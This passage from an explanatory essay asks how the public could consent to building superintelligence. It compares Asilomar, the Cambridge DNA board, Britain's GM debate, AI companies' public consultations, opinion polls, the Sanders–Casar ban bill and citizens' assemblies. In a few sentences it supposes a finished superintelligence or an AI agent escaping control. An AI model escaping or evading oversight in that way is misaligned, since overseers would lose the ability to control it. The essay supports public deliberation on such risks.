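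Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone or to block a project alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support such a rule, and notes that the three philosophers concede this. One of their cautionary examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But individual dissenters have also done a great deal of good. The case for restraint is strongest when a mistake would be permanent.

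### Messages to other stars

The dispute over sending messages to extraterrestrials is a smaller example of the same problem. Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can send a message, and a hostile response could affect everyone. In February 2015, dozens of scientists and other public figures, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent one. They wrote that the decision should not depend on "the wishes of a few individuals with access to powerful communications equipment" (Associations Now, 2015). Others wanted to start transmitting, as Drake (2015) reported in *Instead of Waiting for E.T. to Phone, Let's Call E.T*. Supporters say that radio and television signals have already revealed where we are, and that contact might bring great benefits.

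Hatfield and Trueblood (2020), in *SETI and Democracy*, point out that the 2015 statement left open what a worldwide discussion would involve. A 1989 protocol for astronomers said that nobody should reply to a signal before international consultations, and left the procedure for these to a separate agreement. The October 2025 update, described in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), still leaves the procedure to a separate agreement and doesn't cover messages that people send before they have detected anyone.

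*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports that people have kept sending messages into space without international consultation, except for the records aboard the two Voyager probes. Hatfield and Trueblood describe how three people designed the plaques for the Pioneer probes of the early 1970s in three weeks. In 2008, half a million users of the social network Bebo took part in choosing a message for a planet around another star, but they had no vote on whether to send it.

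In a 2019 survey of 2,000 British adults commissioned by Hatfield and Trueblood, 56 percent said they would vote to make contact with extraterrestrials and 13 percent said they would vote against it. Only 11 percent thought a citizens' assembly should determine humanity's reply to a message. Calls for a worldwide discussion have had little effect because nobody has organised one and nobody can stop a sender who refuses to wait.

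### Secrecy and speed

Some information is too dangerous to share with everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Merely announcing the discovery might help someone make a weapon, so a public consultation could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A developer that found a cheap way to train dangerous AI models would face the same problem.

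People can decide whether to allow a technology without learning how to build it. In the late 1970s the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, arguing that secrecy let a small security elite control nuclear policy. The public could have debated that policy without knowing the mechanism. For AI, inspectors with access to secret details could report whether a developer had met conditions the public had set. Hiding a project's existence is much harder to justify, because people who don't know about a project can't ask for a say in it.

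Speed may be the harder problem. To address it, Landemore proposes in Noema consulting people in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and should never do, and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, if there was time, local, national and global citizens' assemblies would revise or replace it.

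Landemore admits that the first stage has serious weaknesses. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but about seven billion people don't use it. AI models would also summarise the answers, and an investigation by The Economist found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in a survey of 88 countries. Landemore suggests having several models debate the results to create a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all of the models.

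Much of the consultation could happen before an emergency. Hatfield and Trueblood recommend this for contact with extraterrestrials, since some decisions might have to be made very quickly. With AI, people could agree in advance which test results should halt a training run, who can order the halt and who can lift it. The public could spend months discussing these rules, and a developer could still halt a run within hours.

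## What happens when members of the public are asked?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some genetic research while a board of residents studied the risks, and then turned almost all of the board's advice into law. Since 2023 AI companies have consulted many more people than Cambridge did. Some of those consultations changed the rules a chatbot follows, but none let the public decide whether a company should build a more powerful model.

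### Asilomar, where scientists decided alone

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a small committee of American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA from bacteria or other viruses.

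About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to agree on how recombinant DNA research could resume. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg drew up the final guest list and how sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. On the third day the participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, signed by biologists who worked in the field. The signers wrote that the decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

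That evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say. They also explained who might be liable after an accident. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. A day later a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

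Few consultations have changed policy as quickly as this one. The participants ran the laboratories, the NIH paid for much of their work, and they had already stopped the experiments in question. But people who did not attend had agreed to nothing, and Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and court cases.

One argument for leaving the matter to experts was that the material was difficult. Even these scientists had trouble absorbing one working group's long report on the hazards of altered bacteria in the three and a half days they had. Residents of Cambridge, who soon had to work through much of the same material, had months to do it.

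### A city board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA work. The NIH graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms, and Harvard's would be P3. After a local newspaper ran an alarming article, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The council later extended it, and it lasted about seven months in all.

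The council also asked for a review board. City Manager James Sullivan picked residents "from different walks of life" for it, and explained in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) why he had rejected two other designs. He expected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to spend its time fighting over the neutral members. He thought a panel of scientists would be hard to assemble, because scientists had started the dispute and most who understood it had already taken a side.

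Cramer reported nine members in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*, though later accounts count eight. They included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor. One was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so calling the members "lay" meant that they did no research of this kind and had no stake in it. Sullivan didn't choose them by lot, and two had served on the city council.

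Cambridge Day describes a board that met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It could hire its own consultants and ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

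The board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH's guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton found in *DNA, Eventually* that both sides admired the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the rule about weakened bacteria made P3 laboratories safe enough for P4 experiments.

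On 7 February 1977 the council passed the rules by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous class of experiments and set up a city committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories. Each institution's safety committee had to include someone from the community. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

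The arrangement lasted for decades. In 1980 the council recalled the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980), and the following year it extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work. The oversight committee still appears, under a slightly different name, in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022).

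Cambridge is the best example here of residents shaping a decision about a new technology, but it was a fairly easy case. The board approved research that powerful local institutions wanted, so its success is little evidence of what would have happened if it had recommended a ban. The wait also had little effect on Harvard, whose P3 laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977 anyway. It affected MIT more, since some of its laboratories were already finished.

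Sullivan had also given the board the narrow task of finding out whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, which probably made agreement easier. George Church, a geneticist who was then starting out in Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard, told the Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism.

### Volunteers and recruits in Britain

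Sullivan could choose eight or nine people he trusted to be fair, but a national consultation open to everyone mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, *GM Nation?*, shows how much this can matter, because the organisers also recruited people who had not volunteered.

Anyone could attend the roughly 675 public meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. More than half said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue, who met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning more on their own, and then met again.

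The recruits began less hostile and much less certain than the volunteers. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that GM crops might have some benefits, for example in medicine or for poor countries. But they also worried more about the risks, and on balance their opposition hardened. In a separate survey of 1,363 people that summer, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and more than 36 percent were neither for nor against. The volunteers had therefore exaggerated the strength of public feeling, but were right that it leaned against GM.

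The debate had little visible effect on the government's decision. Ministers had promised only to respond to the debate. In March 2004 they refused a general ban, approved one GM maize in principle, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had found that growing them harmed wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks, blaming the conditions attached to the approval, and it never reached British farms.

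Britain had a pause, as Cambridge had, because companies had agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the field trials were over. But Cambridge's council had asked a small board for a recommendation it could pass into law, while British ministers had received thousands of opinions about GM crops in general. The ministers had to decide about particular crops, and the field trials gave much more specific evidence on those.

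### A village agrees and a government refuses

A gene drive makes almost all of an animal's offspring inherit a chosen gene, so that the gene can spread through a wild population. People in one village may welcome that, but the animals will also spread to places where people have not agreed to it. Target Malaria, an international research project, hopes to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, and it has tried to win local agreement in stages.

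In Burkina Faso, researchers spent years talking to people in the village of Bana before releasing genetically modified mosquitoes there in July 2019. The insects were sterile males without a gene drive, so the genetic modification could not spread. The team asked individual households before collecting mosquitoes inside their homes. For the release, it sought the agreement of the whole community, because residents who objected could not avoid the mosquitoes. Critics, including African campaign groups, said that villagers had heard too little about the risks.

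In August 2025, shortly after a new release in another village, Burkina Faso's government ordered the project to stop. The villagers' agreement had given the researchers a good reason to proceed, but it didn't protect the project when the national government changed its mind.

### How statements from the public became rules for a model

The best-documented public consultation on AI took place in 2023. Anthropic had been training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that the training process uses to judge which of two responses is better. Its staff had written the list, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, then asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write another. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the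 invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had struggled in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

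The researchers made many choices of their own. They started the discussion with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements.

To choose among them, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. If 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agreed, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the statement would fail even though a large majority of all participants supported it. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent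 in the other would just miss, at 0.72. This method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also favours statements that hardly anyone dislikes.

The researchers chose the cut-off only to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

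About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained and compared two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
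| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | Slightly worse | Slightly better |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

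The improvement was relatively large for disability, one of the nine categories of bias. The difference in harmlessness was barely significant, and its size suggests that raters preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 percent of comparisons. The political result probably reflects the public's wish for impartiality. The model trained on the public's principles more often declined to give a political opinion, and because Americans usually have one, its answers looked less like theirs.

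The bias result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the public writes better rules than experts do. A group of experts who cared about disability might have produced the same improvement. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, or ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict. The experiment used a small model from 2023 that newer models have long since surpassed, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

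The exercise did affect a commercial product. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) credits it with one additional principle, on respect for the rights of people with disabilities. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, but Landemore writes in Noema that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, without consulting the public.

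### Ten prototypes and a survey at OpenAI

OpenAI began by offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic methods of deciding "what rules AI systems should follow", within the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that the grants covered only how models behave, although OpenAI accepted that democratic oversight might also help with questions such as AI's economic impact.

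Rappler reported that in one of the prototype projects, 85 percent of participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to any policy they chose. Taking part also made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build on the prototypes. Landemore, who had advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

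The team's first substantial result, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), came in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 difficult prompts, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

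OpenAI staff and an AI model turned those disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. During the review, staff considered dangers the participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass political manipulation. This was a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could have told the participants about those dangers and asked them again. It did not check the final proposals with them either. It also said it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users and other companies cannot override.

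Public input did change OpenAI's rules, but the participants could not know in advance which of their views would count, and they could not appeal.

### Small discussions and very large interviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, put more emphasis on discussion. According to Noema, Meta's 2022 forum with Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 Meta held two more forums, both on generative AI and each with over 1,000 people. They discussed subjects such as how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data. Landemore sees the forums as proof that deliberation works at a large scale, but she calls them one-off pilots and wants Meta to make them permanent.

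Anthropic has reached the most people. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews in 70 languages with 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and later whether AI could be developed in ways that went against their values. It adapted its follow-up questions to their replies, and Claude sorted the answers.

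The most common hope was to do better work, the main wish of 19 percent. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable, which 27 percent mentioned. About 22 percent worried about jobs and the economy, 15 percent about the lack of laws or democratic oversight, and 7 percent about extinction or loss of control.

Like the visitors to the British meetings, these people had selected themselves, but they leaned the other way. They already used Claude and liked it enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. A larger sample does not remove that kind of bias, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company also says the interviews will inform how it builds Claude. It named further research, including a study of Claude's effect on users' wellbeing, but no decision that the interviews had changed.

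A second project also reached people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted by the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried that it would take jobs, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it. A company that asks only its customers will therefore hear less about this worry than one that asks the public.

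### Adjusting the product or deciding whether to build it

Lovely argues that these consultations are little more than market research, because companies ask people how they would "tweak" AI, "not whether it should exist at all", and remain free to ignore the answers.

The second half of the complaint is accurate, since every AI company described here kept the final decision. The first half needs some qualification. When Anthropic and YouGov asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, one of the options was to slow development for safety. About 27 percent put it in their top three, compared with 47 percent for making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent for putting safety before growth. Fifteen percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list.

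At least one company has asked something close to Lovely's question, but it did so in a survey, after the money was committed and the work had begun, and nobody had promised to act on the result.

Lovely also claims that people would vote against building a machine to replace them if given the chance. That may be right, but these figures can't confirm it. Someone who strongly favours a slowdown might still have ranked three other measures above it, and 48 percent of the same Americans named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. The gap between this survey's 27 percent and the 63 percent who favoured a pause in the Wall Street Journal poll is probably due more to the different questions than to a change of opinion.

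Evidence that public input changed a model is a fair answer to the charge that consultation is only for show. A blind person who finds Claude easier to use has gained something real. But this evidence does not answer Lovely's main objection, because people who helped improve a chatbot have not consented to a decision to build superintelligence.

Dario Amodei's statements suggest that a larger role for the public would come late. According to Lovely, he said in February 2026 that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are slow. In September he told CBS that he would accept some kind of joint governance by democratic governments, which he called "the work of years". He has also written that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. If he is right about both, the technology will arrive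 before the oversight. He is right that legislatures are slow, since Cambridge's council needed seven months to settle a much smaller matter.

### Why some exercises changed decisions

The size of a consultation had little to do with its influence. Eight or nine residents changed the law in Cambridge, while 37,000 questionnaires in Britain and 80,508 interviews with Claude users had no comparable effect.

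| Exercise | Was the disputed work on hold? | Who had the final say? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Yes, by the scientists' own choice | The scientists and the NIH | Rules for federally funded laboratories |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Yes, under a city moratorium | The city council | A city law with inspections |
| *GM Nation?*, 2003 | Yes, by agreement with industry | National ministers | A decision based mainly on field trials |
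| Bana, before the 2019 release | Yes, until the village agreed | The project and national regulators | A release, then a government ban on the project in 2025 |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | No | Anthropic | An experimental model and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | No | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Interviews with Claude users, 2025 | No | Anthropic | Further research |

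The pause helped in Cambridge. Harvard and MIT needed the board to finish before it could end, so their scientists had a strong reason to explain the research to residents, and they did so at street stalls, on the radio and during laboratory tours. An AI company that keeps training while it consults the public needs an answer much less. A pause was not enough in Britain, though, because the people consulted there had not been asked for something that ministers could simply adopt.

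It also mattered that someone with power over the work had asked a precise question. Cambridge's council asked whether it should permit P3 research and received a list of rules. OpenAI's participants compared answers to specific prompts, which is probably why the company could use some of what they said. "What do you want from AI?" is a more interesting question, but the replies are compatible with almost any decision.

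Having more time probably improved the advice, too. Cambridge's board spent about 100 hours on testimony and deliberation, and the opponents of the research respected its conclusion. People can vote on 38 short statements in a few minutes, which is long enough to say whether they want a polite chatbot but hardly long enough to weigh a risk of extinction against cures for disease.

The successes may be partly explained by the advice itself, which required little sacrifice from the people in charge, both in Cambridge and in the AI exercises. None of these panels got a powerful institution to abandon a profitable project. The closest case was SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment with no profits at stake. Consultation may work well for setting conditions on projects but badly for stopping them.

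A government could still try Cambridge's method on frontier AI. It could suspend training runs above a certain size, give a board of residents a few months and its own technical staff, and ask under what conditions, if any, the runs should resume. The main obstacle would be that rivals might continue training during the pause and gain lasting power over the country that paused. Cambridge's councillors could stop research at Harvard without worrying that Stanford would gain that kind of power over their city.

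## What would count as public agreement to build superintelligence?

Everyone in Cambridge knew how the moratorium could end, because the city council had imposed it and could vote to lift it. The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is much vaguer about how the ban would end. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, with signatures from across the political spectrum. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence that calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

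### The undefined condition

The press release says that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cites an opinion poll as evidence, but it doesn't say what result would count as agreement. The threshold could be 51 percent of American adults or two-thirds of everyone on Earth.

For some people, the second condition adds nothing to the first. Someone who objects to superintelligence only because it might kill everyone would presumably stop objecting once scientists agreed that it was safe. But the press release also mentions lost jobs and lost freedoms, and scientific agreement on safety would not reassure people who worry about those. Winning them over would take some agreement on who gains from superintelligence and who controls it, so the second condition requires political conflicts to be at least partly settled first.

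Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the argument that followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign, because enforcing it would need some kind of global coordination. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of calling for a ban before working out the details, but a weaker one of not defining what would lift the ban, because nobody meant to allow child labour again once the public supported it.

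A company might also try to create the buy-in itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled people there saying they needed "to sell the public on AGI", or the public would be angry and stop them from building it. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Few had to, because people mostly accepted new products by buying them, but refusing to buy a superintelligence would not protect anyone from it.

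A better definition of public agreement would require that the people asked understand the choice, that they can say no, and that someone with power must act on their answer.

### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted in the autumn of 2025. According to Hardin, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the present course of unregulated development. The 5 percent seems to belong with a different result, the 73 percent who wanted robust regulation, although Mowshowitz contrasts it with the 64 percent.

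Tegmark went further and said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone outside the 5 percent, including anyone who was unsure. In its analysis of the same poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so many of the 95 percent may accept a good deal of progress. It also found that most people expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually. Some of them may have asked for regulation because they thought a ban was hopeless.

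A year later, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac University asked about danger in a September 2026 poll.

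| Poll | Subject of the question | Result | What the result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety | 64% said it should | Whether they would want it after that |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Whether they want superintelligence later or never |
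| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned | What they want anyone to do about it |

The two 64 percent figures match by coincidence. Someone could think that AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence in 2040, and a person worried about AI could want America to build superintelligence before China does. The Statement's second condition depends on whether people would agree to superintelligence if they knew who would control it and scientists thought it was safe.

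Even a well-worded poll would be a poor way to end a ban. Suppose that support for building superintelligence stays at 48 percent, and a pollster asks a new random sample of 2,000 people every month. Each poll has a little under a 4 percent chance of showing majority support by luck. Over four years, the chance that at least one poll shows a majority is more than 80 percent. A company that wanted permission could wait for a favorable result, unless the rules fixed the date and the question in advance. All three polls also asked only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population.

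### What would lift a ban passed by Congress

A legislature can turn public opinion into a law that companies must obey. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would do this. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence and a separate pause on other advanced AI.

The ban is permanent, with no provision for lifting it if scientists or the public change their minds, so a later Congress would have to repeal it. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its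 approval before releasing a system. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

So the bill doesn't use the Statement's test for either restriction. No amount of public support would lift the ban without a new law, and the pause could end without anyone asking the public again. An earlier bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, came closer to that test. It would place a moratorium on new AI data centres, and a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, so elected representatives would have to vote to end it.

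The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also covers more than its name suggests. The institute's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but Sanders and Casar would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also ban any system with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the first of these is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw some AI that people already use.

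Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar says the ban would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. But someone who told a pollster that superintelligence should be delayed has not necessarily agreed to give up an existing model. Conversely, if a government asked people to approve "superintelligence" and defined it loosely, people who wanted a tireless office assistant might be counted as approving something that could overthrow the government.

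In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The original bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Its failure would not mean that Americans had agreed to superintelligence, because companies can keep developing it unless Congress acts to stop them.

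### Assemblies and referendums

Ireland has combined a small, well-informed group with a binding vote of the whole country. In 2016 its parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a judge to chair it. Its first subject was the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Members spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and in April 2017, 64 percent voted to allow abortion without requiring a particular reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's recommendations, and the government published the law it planned to pass. In May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66 percent to 34.

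Irish voters have also turned proposals down. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, with 68 and 74 percent voting no. A later assembly had recommended changing those parts of the constitution, though the government wrote its own wording. An Irish government can ignore an assembly by not calling a referendum, but it can't change the constitution without the voters' approval.

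France relied on a promise instead. In 2019 President Macron's government chose 150 people by lot to propose fair ways of cutting the country's emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The members made 149 proposals, and he rejected three almost at once, including a tax on dividends.

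Counts differ on how many of the rest became law. The government said it had carried out about 100 at least in part, some through the climate law of August 2021. The environmental news site Reporterre found that only about 10 percent had survived unchanged. In early 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Macron had also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording and it never took place.

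A referendum can stop a project even after it is finished and paid for. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up their first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. The no side won with 50.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and the plant has never produced nuclear power. An unused reactor is harmless, but a finished superintelligence might escape, or someone might steal a copy, so a vote on superintelligence would have to come before the training run that could produce it.

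An assembly of ordinary people can decide how much risk a society should accept and what it should get in return, and it can take months to do so. It is poorly suited to working out why an AI agent escaped from a test, which specialists may have to do within hours. Officials have to handle the emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers beforehand and review their conduct afterwards.

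This division of labour is sensible, but values and technical facts are hard to keep apart. Suppose an assembly decides to accept at most a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Someone then has to estimate the risk, and researchers disagree about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. Whoever chose the estimators could therefore decide the result, so the assembly would have to say whose estimates counted and what should happen if they conflicted.

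### Asking the whole world

In Noema, Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation that would begin with chatbot interviews, followed by online discussion and then citizens' assemblies. One opening question would be what people want AI to do for them, "if anything", which leaves some room for them to refuse it. The organisers would report the answers by region, because she expects Western participants to care more about privacy and participants in Africa and India to care more about development and control over their own data.

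The result would be a global constitution for AI. Landemore doesn't expect any court to enforce it, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. A country that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. That would give the constitution some force, though mostly against countries that need chips from others.

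She admits that an unrepresentative part of humanity would write the first draft, but she replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this. That is a fair reply for rules that people can amend. But if a company relied on the first draft to build a superintelligence that nobody could later control, there might be no chance to correct the draft.

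Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final global assembly. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups can discuss AI but cannot make binding rules. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI, supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and others, wants assemblies of ordinary people to feed into the Dialogue. The campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue in July 2026 and held workshops in September to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. This might make the Dialogue better informed about what people want, but it would not give the Dialogue power to stop anyone. Also in September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

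Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present their draft treaty as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members could sanction countries that stayed out and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project.

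Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. They want few parties to be able to change the treaty's terms, so that the council can respond quickly. Although they quote both of the Statement's conditions, they describe a halt that would last, possibly for decades, until people could develop superintelligence safely. If the council decided that this had become possible, two governments could end the halt for everyone.

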